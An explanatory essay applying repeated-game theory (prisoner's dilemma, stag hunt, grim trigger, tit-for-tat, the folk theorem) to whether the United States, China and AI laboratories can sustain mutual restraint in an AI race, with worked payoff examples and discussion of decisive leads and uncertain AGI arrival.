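# Can repeated-game strategies sustain international restraint in an AI race?

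## What is restraint in an AI race, and why is it hard to keep?

An AI race is a competition in which each side develops artificial intelligence faster, or with less care, because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Restraint means holding back when going further would bring a private advantage. A side defects when it breaks an agreement to hold back, and cheats when it does so in secret. Restraint is hard to keep because, although both sides may prefer a slower and safer race, each may do better still if only the other slows down.

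### The players and what they could hold back

The United States and China are the states that matter most. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. The laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, also matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among the leading Chinese ones. The gap between the two groups is small. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese) 4.4 months behind the best American proprietary ones.

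People disagree about whether the real race is between states or between companies. Critics quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) call the race between the two states largely a fiction and say the real one is among companies, most of them American. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express), says companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and that countries face the same problem with each other.

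The players might restrain three things. The first is the pace of development, meaning how quickly a laboratory trains and releases more capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work advances. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei explicitly says this does not require a halt to training.

A laboratory takes a safety shortcut when it skips or weakens tests, safeguards or security to develop or release sooner. Governments can do something similar by dropping rules that would have required the tests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of an arms race with China has led American politicians of both parties to judge regulation by whether it would slow the country down.

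Public subsidies let a country's laboratories and chipmakers build more than private investors would pay for. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that successive American administrations have used industrial and trade policy to promote innovation at home and to keep critical technology from competitors, and that China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives.

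Formal models often do not separate the pace of development, shortcuts on safety, and subsidies. In the RAND study, a country chooses between a baseline and an accelerated strategy, and accelerating means shifting resources away from reducing risk. This makes pace and shortcuts a single choice and leaves out subsidies. In practice, a bargain over only one of the three would leave rivals free to compete through the other two. A laboratory could keep to an agreed release schedule but skip safety tests, and a government could honour promises on both schedules and tests while paying for twice as many data centres.

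### Nobody to enforce the bargain

Two companies in one country can sign a contract and enforce it in court, or their government can order both to comply. The United States and China have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that consent to its jurisdiction, and both countries hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Laboratories in California and Hangzhou have no common regulator either. The Korea Times describes a path that begins with voluntary pledges and ends with an international enforcement body. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 has no means of enforcement or verification.

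Any bargain between the two sides therefore has to be self-enforcing. Each side must believe it is better off keeping the bargain than breaking it, given what it expects the other to do.

### The four payoffs

Whether that holds depends on how each side ranks four outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives each outcome a number, called a payoff, and a letter:

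- T, the temptation, is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back.
- R, the reward, is the payoff when both hold back.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff when both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a side that holds back while the rival races.

In the table below, "race" means going further on whatever the bargain covers, whether pace, shortcuts or subsidies. Each cell lists the payoff to the United States first and the payoff to China second. The numbers are invented for illustration (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0, S = 0.6), and each includes both the gains and the dangers that a player expects.

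| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Suppose the two sides choose once, at the same time. If China holds back, the United States gets 2.5 by holding back too and 3.2 by racing, a gain of 0.7. If China races, the United States gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing, a gain of 0.4. The United States therefore does better by racing, whatever China does. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for China.

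Both sides race and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had held back. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't change the outcome, because racing still earns a side 0.7 more than keeping its promise if the other side keeps its own, and 0.4 more if the other side doesn't. Game theorists call any game with the payoff order T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma.

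*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one-shot model of this problem for AI. Several teams each choose a level of safety, and the team with the highest capability minus its chosen level of safety builds the first AI. The more the teams resent the idea of a rival winning, the less safety they choose. Because they choose only once, no team can respond when a rival cuts corners on safety.

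Many later writers describe the contest between the two states in the same way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because a few months' lead could decide who dominates and each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it. His 2024 essay is quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher.

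### When the order of the payoffs changes

The trap depends on T being larger than R. T could fall from 3.2 to 2.2, for example, if a country that races alone came to expect that it would bring a disaster on itself. With the other payoffs unchanged, a side whose rival holds back would then get 2.5 by holding back and only 2.2 by racing. But a side whose rival races would still do better by racing, so the game would have two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

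This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The obstacle to restraint is doubt about the other side. With these numbers, holding back makes sense for a side only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same (0.4 divided by 0.7), so two governments that would both honour a treaty could still race out of suspicion. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* starts from this situation, in which universal restraint might suit every rival best, but no rival can count on the rest to show it.

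Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race, because cooperation would prevent dangerous mistakes and bring commercial gains that neither country could get alone. But their argument shows only that mutual cooperation beats mutual hostility (R > P), which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt also requires that neither country would want to pull ahead while the other held back, and showing that requires an argument about danger.

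Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a single round, this is true only if a state's payoff from mutual restraint (R) exceeds its payoff from racing while the other holds back (T).

The answer may also depend on what is being restrained. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is plausible, though it is not a finding. A laboratory that tests its models properly may have little reason to stop if its competitors test theirs, whereas a lead in capability is attractive whatever the others do.

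In the third case, T returns to 3.2 and P rises from 1.0 to 2.8, which puts it above R. Both sides now prefer racing over mutual restraint, which game theorists call a deadlock. Both sides race, and there is no bargain to enforce because neither would gain from one.

Few writers use the word for AI, but some positions come close to it. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, finds that Chinese companies and officials believe AI is still a long way from being able to rapidly improve itself, and he asks why they would agree to a slowdown when they see no imminent crisis and are trying to catch up. Public statements are weak evidence of payoffs, though, because a government that hopes for better terms has reason to sound uninterested in any. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic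 preservation'*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says both that China will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technology and that the principle of accepting reciprocal constraints still applies.

### Why the order depends on beliefs

Abraham and colleagues show exactly where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. In their single-round model one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The winner gets A and the other country gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. And if either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the added danger. In the letters used here:

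- R = ½A + ½B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = ½A + ½B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives the gain from racing against a restrained rival, (½ − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the value of the extra speed, which grows with the gap between winning and losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this value exceeds c and a stag hunt otherwise. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, the extra speed is worth 2. With a danger of c = 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, they become R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, a stag hunt. The same technology and rival can therefore produce either game, depending on how dangerous the players think acceleration is.

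*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the danger as a probability. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If a world in which nobody builds the AI counts as zero, racing against a restrained rival is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). For a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates. But the ratio of nine to one is an assumption, and for a player who thinks disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent.

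Deadlock cannot arise in the RAND model, because a mutual race always lowers both countries' payoffs by c without changing either one's chance of winning. It can arise in the post's model if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing and the danger is small. It also appears in the single-round payoffs of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over the whole game, however, unsafe play accumulates a risk of disaster. If that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two players who always play safe do better than two who never do.

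Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a pause becomes easier to sustain as states come to see a loss of control as more costly or the winner's advantage as smaller. The researchers stress that states act on the cost they perceive, whatever the true cost.

The two sides may perceive the race differently, and it takes only one side that prefers to race to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose American leaders fear disaster and have the stag hunt's T of 2.2, while Chinese leaders do not and have a T of 3.2. China then races whatever the United States does. The United States expects this and races too, because it gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by holding back.

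### The Davos exchange

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei, who heads a rival laboratory, agreed. "I think that would be better for the world," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. When the moderator replied that he could just slow down, Amodei answered, according to the Forum's transcript, that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records a separate appearance that week, in which Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other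 big AI companies were willing to. "I think so," he said.

Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the same remarks to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did, which is a stag hunt. Either game can arise in their model. At low risk, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, and at high risk, it stops if and only if the rival stops.

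Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer to Chang fits the stag hunt better, because he was willing to join a pause rather than race ahead of everyone else. Amodei's insistence on enforcement suggests that he thinks China, by contrast, would prefer to keep racing while the Americans held back. He was much less worried about Hassabis. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between the two of them, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". He named no contract or regulator that would enforce an agreement between them, but their laboratories, unlike the players in the table, will face the same choice again with each new model.

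## How can the threat of retaliation hold rivals to a bargain?

A laboratory that releases a new model every few months faces the choice in the payoff table repeatedly, and so does a government that revises its AI policy every year. Game theorists call each round a stage game and the whole series a repeated game. In a repeated game, each side can base its next move on what the other did before. A country considering racing must then weigh the 0.7 it would gain this round against what it would lose later from its rival's response.

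The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and it lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 now, and the same payoff one round later counts as 0.81. A payoff of 1 in every round, forever, adds up to 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

### The threat to race for ever

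The simplest retaliatory strategy is to hold back until the rival races, and then to race in every later round. Game theorists call this grim trigger, because the punishment never ends. Suppose both sides follow it, and each sees what the other did at the end of every round.

A country that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it races instead, it gets T once. Its rival then races for ever, so the best it can do is to keep racing too, for P in every later round. That path is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

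R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The political scientist Robert Axelrod gives the same condition for a strategy of "permanent retaliation" in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). With the payoffs in the table, the threshold for δ is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. At δ = 0.9, holding back is worth 25 and racing 12.2. At δ = 0.2, holding back is worth 3.1 and racing 3.5, so the threat no longer deters racing.

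The threshold is higher when mutual racing is less unpleasant. If P were 2.2 instead of 1.0, δ would have to be at least 0.7, because the defector would lose less from a return to racing. A government that sees no great danger in an open race is therefore hard to deter by threatening one. In the deadlock described earlier, where P is 2.8, the formula gives 1.75, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. A stag hunt needs no such threat, because T is below R.

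The condition becomes simpler if we imagine the two countries in the previous section's RAND model playing repeatedly, with a new prize each time. Let v be the value of the extra speed and c, as before, the loss from the added danger. Then T − R is v − c and T − P is v, so the threshold for δ is 1 − c/v. With v = 2 and c = 1, restraint needs a δ of at least 0.5. If the players think the loss from the danger is only a tenth of the value of the speed, δ must be at least 0.9.

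A threat deters only if the rival believes it. The usual test is whether the strategies are subgame perfect, meaning that no player could gain by being the only one to depart from them after any history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger passes this test. Once somebody has defected, each side expects the other to race forever, and a country facing a racing rival gets 1.0 by racing but only 0.6 by holding back. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) used this kind of punishment in a much wider class of games. He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single-round game by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

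The test covers only what one player would do alone. After a defection, both countries get 1.0 a round when they could have 2.5, so both would gain by dropping the punishment and starting again. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk after a defection may call off a punishment that also hurts the punisher.

### Tit-for-tat

Grim trigger also rules out a return to restraint after a violation. A player using tit-for-tat holds back in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, so if the rival resumes restraint, the player does too in the next round.

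The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. He invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and played the fourteen entries against one another and against a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, from people who knew what had won before, and tit-for-tat won again. He attributed its success to four properties: a player using it is never the first to defect, retaliates when provoked, goes back to cooperating afterwards, and is easy for the other side to understand.

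Tit-for-tat's victories depended on which other programs were entered. Axelrod calculated that a more lenient program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered that program in the second, it finished 24th, because other entrants had written programs that exploited leniency. Axelrod also proved that when δ is high enough, no single strategy is best against every opponent. A high average score against 62 opponents is of limited use to a government that has one main rival. It needs to know whether either side has a reason to abandon tit-for-tat when both are using it.

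They might be tempted in two ways. One is to race for ever. Against tit-for-tat this brings T once and P afterwards, exactly as it does against grim trigger, so the threshold is again 0.32. The other is to race once, hold back while the rival retaliates, race again, and so on. The payoffs then alternate between T and S, and each pair of rounds is worth T + δS, compared with R + δR for steady restraint. Restraint pays if

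δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37. Axelrod shows that if neither of these deviations pays, no other does, so the larger number is the one that counts. With his own payoffs the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3.

The threat in tit-for-tat, however, is generally not credible. Suppose China races once and both countries otherwise follow the rule. In the next round the United States races, copying China, while China holds back, copying the United States' earlier restraint. They then swap places every round, forever. At δ = 0.9, retaliating in this way is worth 19.7 to the United States, whereas overlooking the defection and holding back is worth 25, because both countries then return to restraint at once.

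So the United States would rather not retaliate, and China can work this out. Deterrence requires a δ of at least 0.37, but retaliation is worth carrying out only if δ is at most 0.37. Even at exactly 0.37, tit-for-tat fails after a round in which both countries have raced. It would then keep them racing for ever, although either could do better by holding back once and starting the alternation.

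The same fault appears with other payoffs. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Kalai, Samet and Stanford about strategies that, like tit-for-tat, respond only to the opponent's moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium built on such a strategy that survives small changes in the discount factor is permanent defection. For cooperation to survive such changes, a player needs to remember whether it is punishing a defection or has just committed one.

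### Punishments that end

A punishment can be both limited and credible if everyone knows when it starts and stops. Suppose that both countries hold back, but that if either races, both race for the next n rounds and then both return to restraint. A defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in each round of the punishment, so restraint pays if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment is enough, because the defector gains 0.7 and loses 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. For each length of punishment, the table below gives the lowest δ at which the threat works and the defector's loss at δ = 0.9.

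| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ | Loss at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 13.5 |

This threat is credible because a country that holds back while its rival is racing gets 0.6 instead of 1.0 and doesn't end the punishment any sooner. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses the same design for two-player games in general. After a defection, the players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to their earlier play. A further defection during the punishment restarts the count.

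Most of the benefit of a longer punishment comes from the second round, which lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.35. Making the punishment permanent lowers it only to 0.32, and the innocent country loses 13.5 as well. No punishment in this game could lower the threshold further, because a country can always secure 1.0 a round by racing. Even moderately patient governments therefore have little reason to threaten an endless race, and a short punishment does much less harm if a country retaliates by mistake.

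### What the discount factor measures

Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less than the present. Players value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and they may never meet again. The discount factor, δ, combines the two. If β is the weight a player gives to a payoff it is certain to receive next round, and p is the chance of a next round, then δ = βp. A player with β = 0.95 and p = 0.9 has a δ of about 0.86.

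Ordinary impatience is unlikely to upset a bargain with these payoffs. An investor who requires a return of 15 percent a year values next year's dollar at 87 cents, so β is 0.87 if each round lasts a year. The investor would have to require more than 200 percent a year for impatience alone to push β below the grim-trigger threshold. The bargain is more vulnerable to a fall in p, the chance that the game continues. With β at 0.87, the threat of endless racing stops working when p falls below about 37 percent.

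Politicians may look less far ahead than their countries do. A leader who expects to lose office soon, and who gives no weight to what happens afterwards, has a low p even if the two states will be rivals for decades. If such a leader puts the chance of still being in power next round at 40 percent and has a β of 0.95, δ is 0.38. At that value, the threat of endless racing is enough to deter a defection, but the threat of a single round of racing is not. The rival's view of the leader also matters, because each side must expect the other to keep the bargain. Axelrod gives the example of a member of Congress who seems likely to lose the next election and whose colleagues will no longer trade favours on trust.

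But when a leader leaves office, the successor usually inherits the rival's retaliation, so a party that hopes to stay in government has reason to care about it. Officials and generals also stay on when leaders leave. Axelrod links the growth of reciprocity in the United States Senate to members' better chances of dealing with each other again. Turnover in Congress at each two-year election fell from about 40 percent in the republic's first forty years to 20 percent or less in the years before he wrote.

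The risk of insolvency weakens the threat of retaliation between companies. Axelrod quotes an account of how, when a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers stop paying and claim that the goods were defective or late, because they no longer expect to need the supplier. Similarly, a laboratory that will run out of money unless its next model impresses investors may gain more from skipping a month of safety tests than it could lose through a rival's response next year. Its rivals know this, so they have less reason to trust it. A laboratory with secure funding can look further ahead. Even if its shareholders plan to sell soon, the price they get depends on the profits that buyers expect later.

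Neither side has to know the other's discount factor exactly. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that when players can see each other's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, everyone only needs to know that the discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. This helps when a player is a group, such as a government. A finance ministry with a δ of 0.9 and a defence ministry with a δ of 0.5 value the future differently, but both would advise their government to keep the bargain under any of the punishments in the table.

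### When the last round is known

All these calculations assume that there could always be another round. Suppose both countries know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, nobody can retaliate later, so both race. In the ninth, both know that the other will race in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither gains by holding back, and they race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Fudenberg and Maskin state that when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed, finite number of times, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every time.

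Restraint can survive if the end is uncertain. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another. This game also lasts ten rounds on average, but the players never know that a round is the last. If they are otherwise perfectly patient, their δ is 0.9 in every round, and the threat of a single retaliatory round of racing is enough to deter them from racing.

Restraint can unravel even if neither side knows exactly when the game will end, as long as both know the latest it could end. If both are sure that it cannot go beyond round fifty, they will race in round fifty if they get there. Expecting that, they have no reason to hold back in round forty-nine, and so on back to the first round. A treaty that expires on a fixed date with no prospect of renewal would create this problem. So might a president's final term, if nobody expected the successor to continue the policy.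 Negotiators can avoid the problem by leaving the treaty's duration open or by agreeing on a renewal well before the old terms run out.

The logic is also less robust than it looks, because it requires each side to be certain that the other will follow it to the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show what happens when each player thinks there is a small chance, ε, that the other is committed to grim trigger regardless of self-interest. Suppose that neither side discounts the future and that ν rounds remain, counting the current one. A country that races now gets at most T + (ν − 1)P. If it holds back, it gets νR when the rival is committed and, at worst, S + (ν − 1)P when it isn't. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is better if

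ε(1.5ν + 0.4) ≥ 2.6.

When ε is 10 percent, this is true as long as at least 18 rounds remain. A game of exactly 100 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which both countries hold back for at least the first 83. But in a game of ten rounds, the same doubt would not guarantee any restraint, and nobody knows how many generations of models the AI race will last.

Actual players often ignore backward induction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five AI models play the prisoner's dilemma against one another and against copies of themselves, using the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. When told that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting only in the last round. The other four still cooperated in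 that round, although defecting would have scored more whatever the opponent did.

The models also differed in how they responded to an uncertain end. The researchers told them the chance that each round would be the last, which ranged from 1 to 50 percent. As this chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, as the theory predicts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't adjust. These results suggest that players who don't reason many steps ahead can show restraint even when the theory predicts they won't. They are weak evidence about governments, which have staff to do such reasoning and face much higher stakes.

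### Many equilibria, including permanent racing

If the players are patient and the end is open, restraint is an equilibrium, but so are many other patterns of play. The folk theorem describes which average payoffs these equilibria can produce. It covers any pair of averages that two players could reach through some pattern of play, provided each gets more than it could guarantee itself if the other tried to hold its payoff down. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, if δ is close enough to 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those averages. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which fails, for example, when all of them always receive identical payoffs.

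In the AI game each country can secure 1.0 per round by racing, so the threat of retaliation can sustain any feasible bargain that gives both more than 1.0, provided they are patient enough. Some of these bargains are very unequal. For example, the United States could race alone in three rounds out of four, with both countries holding back in the fourth. The United States would then average about 3.03 per round and China about 1.08. If China were patient enough, it would still accept this bargain, because the alternative is an open race that gives it 1.0 in every round.

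Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, and it requires no patience. If the rival will race whatever happens, a country that holds back gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. Axelrod proves that a population in which everyone always defects is stable against any single newcomer, whatever the discount factor. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible without making it likely. Cavounidis and colleagues consider it a weakness of the standard theory that it rules out so few outcomes. An analyst who learns that Washington and Beijing are patient and watch each other closely can conclude that they could hold back, but not that they will.

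The outcome then depends on what the two sides expect of each other, and communication can change those expectations. Axelrod leaves talk out of his basic model because he considers words meaningless without actions behind them. That is true of promises made before a game with only one round. In the repeated game, a false promise still earns 0.7, but only until the rival responds. When both sides have enough at stake in later rounds, a promise by each to hold back as long as the other does can be credible, because each would want to keep it if it expected the other to.

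The rivals must also settle on the same bargain out of the many available. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining during the Cold War, observed that people often do this by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. An equal limit on both countries stands out more than one that gives the United States three turns out of four, and a round number for the largest permitted training run stands out more than 83% of that number. But equality could mean that both countries have the same limit on computing power or that both give up the same share of what they have. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China, so the same limit would demand much more of it than the same proportional cut.

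A written treaty can deal with such questions in advance by specifying whether a modified version of an old model counts as a new one, which tests a laboratory may not skip, and how long the other side may suspend its own obligations after a breach. Otherwise, one government might think its conduct was permitted while the other saw a defection and began to punish it. The text doesn't force either side to comply, and the payoffs stay the same unless breaking a treaty itself harms the violator. But it gives both governments the same idea of what restraint is and what follows if it ends. The dialogue on AI between the two governments could provide some of that shared understanding even without any means of enforcement.

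Rivals sometimes restrain themselves without a formal agreement. Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where battalions on both sides often avoided doing each other serious harm between major battles, against their commanders' wishes. French soldiers in one quiet sector told a British officer that they never fired first but answered each shot with two. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each had time to learn how the other would respond.

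One country has to try restraint first, and with the payoffs in the table it risks little by doing so. Suppose that at δ = 0.9 the United States is choosing between tit-for-tat and permanent racing, and does not know which of the two China has chosen. If China always races, the United States loses 0.4 in the first round by starting with restraint, and nothing afterwards. If China plays tit-for-tat, restraint brings the United States 25 instead of 12.2. Restraint is therefore worth trying if the United States thinks the chance that China will reciprocate is more than about 3 percent. The threshold is so low because a country that shows restraint for one round while its rival races loses very little in this game and can still compete on equal terms in the next round.

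## Does the threat still work when the race can be won or can end in disaster?

In the game described so far, a country whose rival races alone loses a little for one round and then competes on equal terms. An AI race may not allow that recovery. Chips, models and know-how carry over from one round to the next, so a country that gains a lead keeps it until the other catches up. The lead could grow so large that the country behind can no longer affect the outcome. Racing could also cause a disaster that ends the game for everyone.

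In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper on dangerous technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise ordinary repeated-game models for leaving out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from period to period. They consider such stocks essential to an arms race. They point out that once the leader is far enough ahead, the follower cannot race effectively even if it decides to.

### A lead that lasts

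The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), shows part of the problem. With T = 3.2, the threshold is 0.32. If one round of racing alone brought 10 instead, δ would have to be at least 0.83, and if it brought 100, at least 0.985. But the threshold never reaches 1, so a patient enough player would still hold back however large the temptation, as long as its rival could retaliate in full.

Now suppose that a country that races alone for one round has a chance w of gaining a decisive lead. If it does, it gets T in every later round. If it doesn't, the rival retaliates as before and both get P. The defector then expects wT + (1 − w)P in each later round, and restraint pays if

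δ ≥ (T − R)/((1 − w)(T − P)).

| Chance that the lead is decisive (w) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 65% | 0.91 |
| 70% | None is high enough |

Above about 68 percent, the threat of racing cannot deter anyone. The defector expects more than 2.5 in every later round, so the more it cares about the future, the more it wants the lead.

Being the first to show restraint also becomes riskier. In the previous section, at δ = 0.9, restraint was worth trying if the United States saw more than about a 3 percent chance that China would reciprocate. Suppose now that w is 50 percent and that a country that has fallen decisively behind gets S forever. If China reciprocates, restraint is still worth 25, but racing is worth 22.1 instead of 12.2. If China always races, the United States loses 2.2 from one round of restraint instead of 0.4. Restraint is therefore worth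 trying only if the chance that China will reciprocate is more than about 43 percent.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the case for expecting a decisive lead. Once a group automates AI research, its systems can improve their successors, so a small initial lead could widen quickly. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and turn its advantage into economic and eventually military dominance. This argument holds only if the lead grows faster than the follower can copy or steal what the leader has learned, and if the leader acts before the follower recovers.

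Stafford and Trager compare two kinds of arms race. If two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes little. But a country gains very little from almost building its first nuclear weapon, and its position changes abruptly once it finishes. They think the race for transformative AI looks more like the second case, although AI also brings returns before any such point. Abraham and colleagues allow for the opposite possibility, that countries that develop the technology later benefit from the first country's efforts. If latecomers benefited enough, being first would not be worth much risk.

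Believing that a lead would be decisive can do damage even if the belief is wrong. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the political scientist Karl Mueller warns against treating the competition as a race in which one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some threshold. His colleague David Frelinger adds that such expectations make countries behave unpredictably. In the formula above, w is the chance as the potential defector estimates it.

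Formal work on military technology supports the worry. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the odds of victory. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a technology over time and choose when to deploy it and how dangerous a version to use. A follower that is far behind gives up. A follower that is closer, and that would hate to see its rival win, takes more risks because it has no other way to get there first. The leader may then take more risks too. So a capable country that is slightly behind may be the greatest danger to a bargain.

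### One prize, arriving at an unknown time

In the previous section, countries played the RAND prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a new prize each time. Abraham and colleagues' own repeated version has only one prize, because they treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p. If it doesn't, both countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and play again. If it does, one country gets A and the other gets B.

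Let T, R, P and S stand for the interim returns, v for the value of extra speed in the final contest and c for the added danger. If both countries follow grim trigger, the RAND condition for restraint becomes

(1 − p)v + p(T − R) < c + (R − P)p²/(1 − p).

The left side is what a country expects to gain from one round of racing alone. If AGI arrives in that round, the extra speed is worth v. If it doesn't, the country still earns a higher interim return. The right side is what the country loses. Both countries will race from then on, so it bears the danger c whenever AGI arrives and gives up R − P in each remaining round.

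With the values used earlier (A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1), v equals 2. If the interim returns are the payoffs in the table (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0, S = 0.6), restraint then holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 58 percent. If the winner's prize is 100 instead of 10, the chance must be below about 21 percent. Without retaliation, restraint would fail in both cases no matter how distant AGI was, because racing alone yields a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does.

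Abraham and colleagues emphasise the hopeful end of this range, where AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round. Interim returns then matter most, and restraint can last as long as mutual restraint yields higher returns than mutual racing. They assume that the chance of arrival stays constant, though they acknowledge that it might rise as knowledge accumulates.

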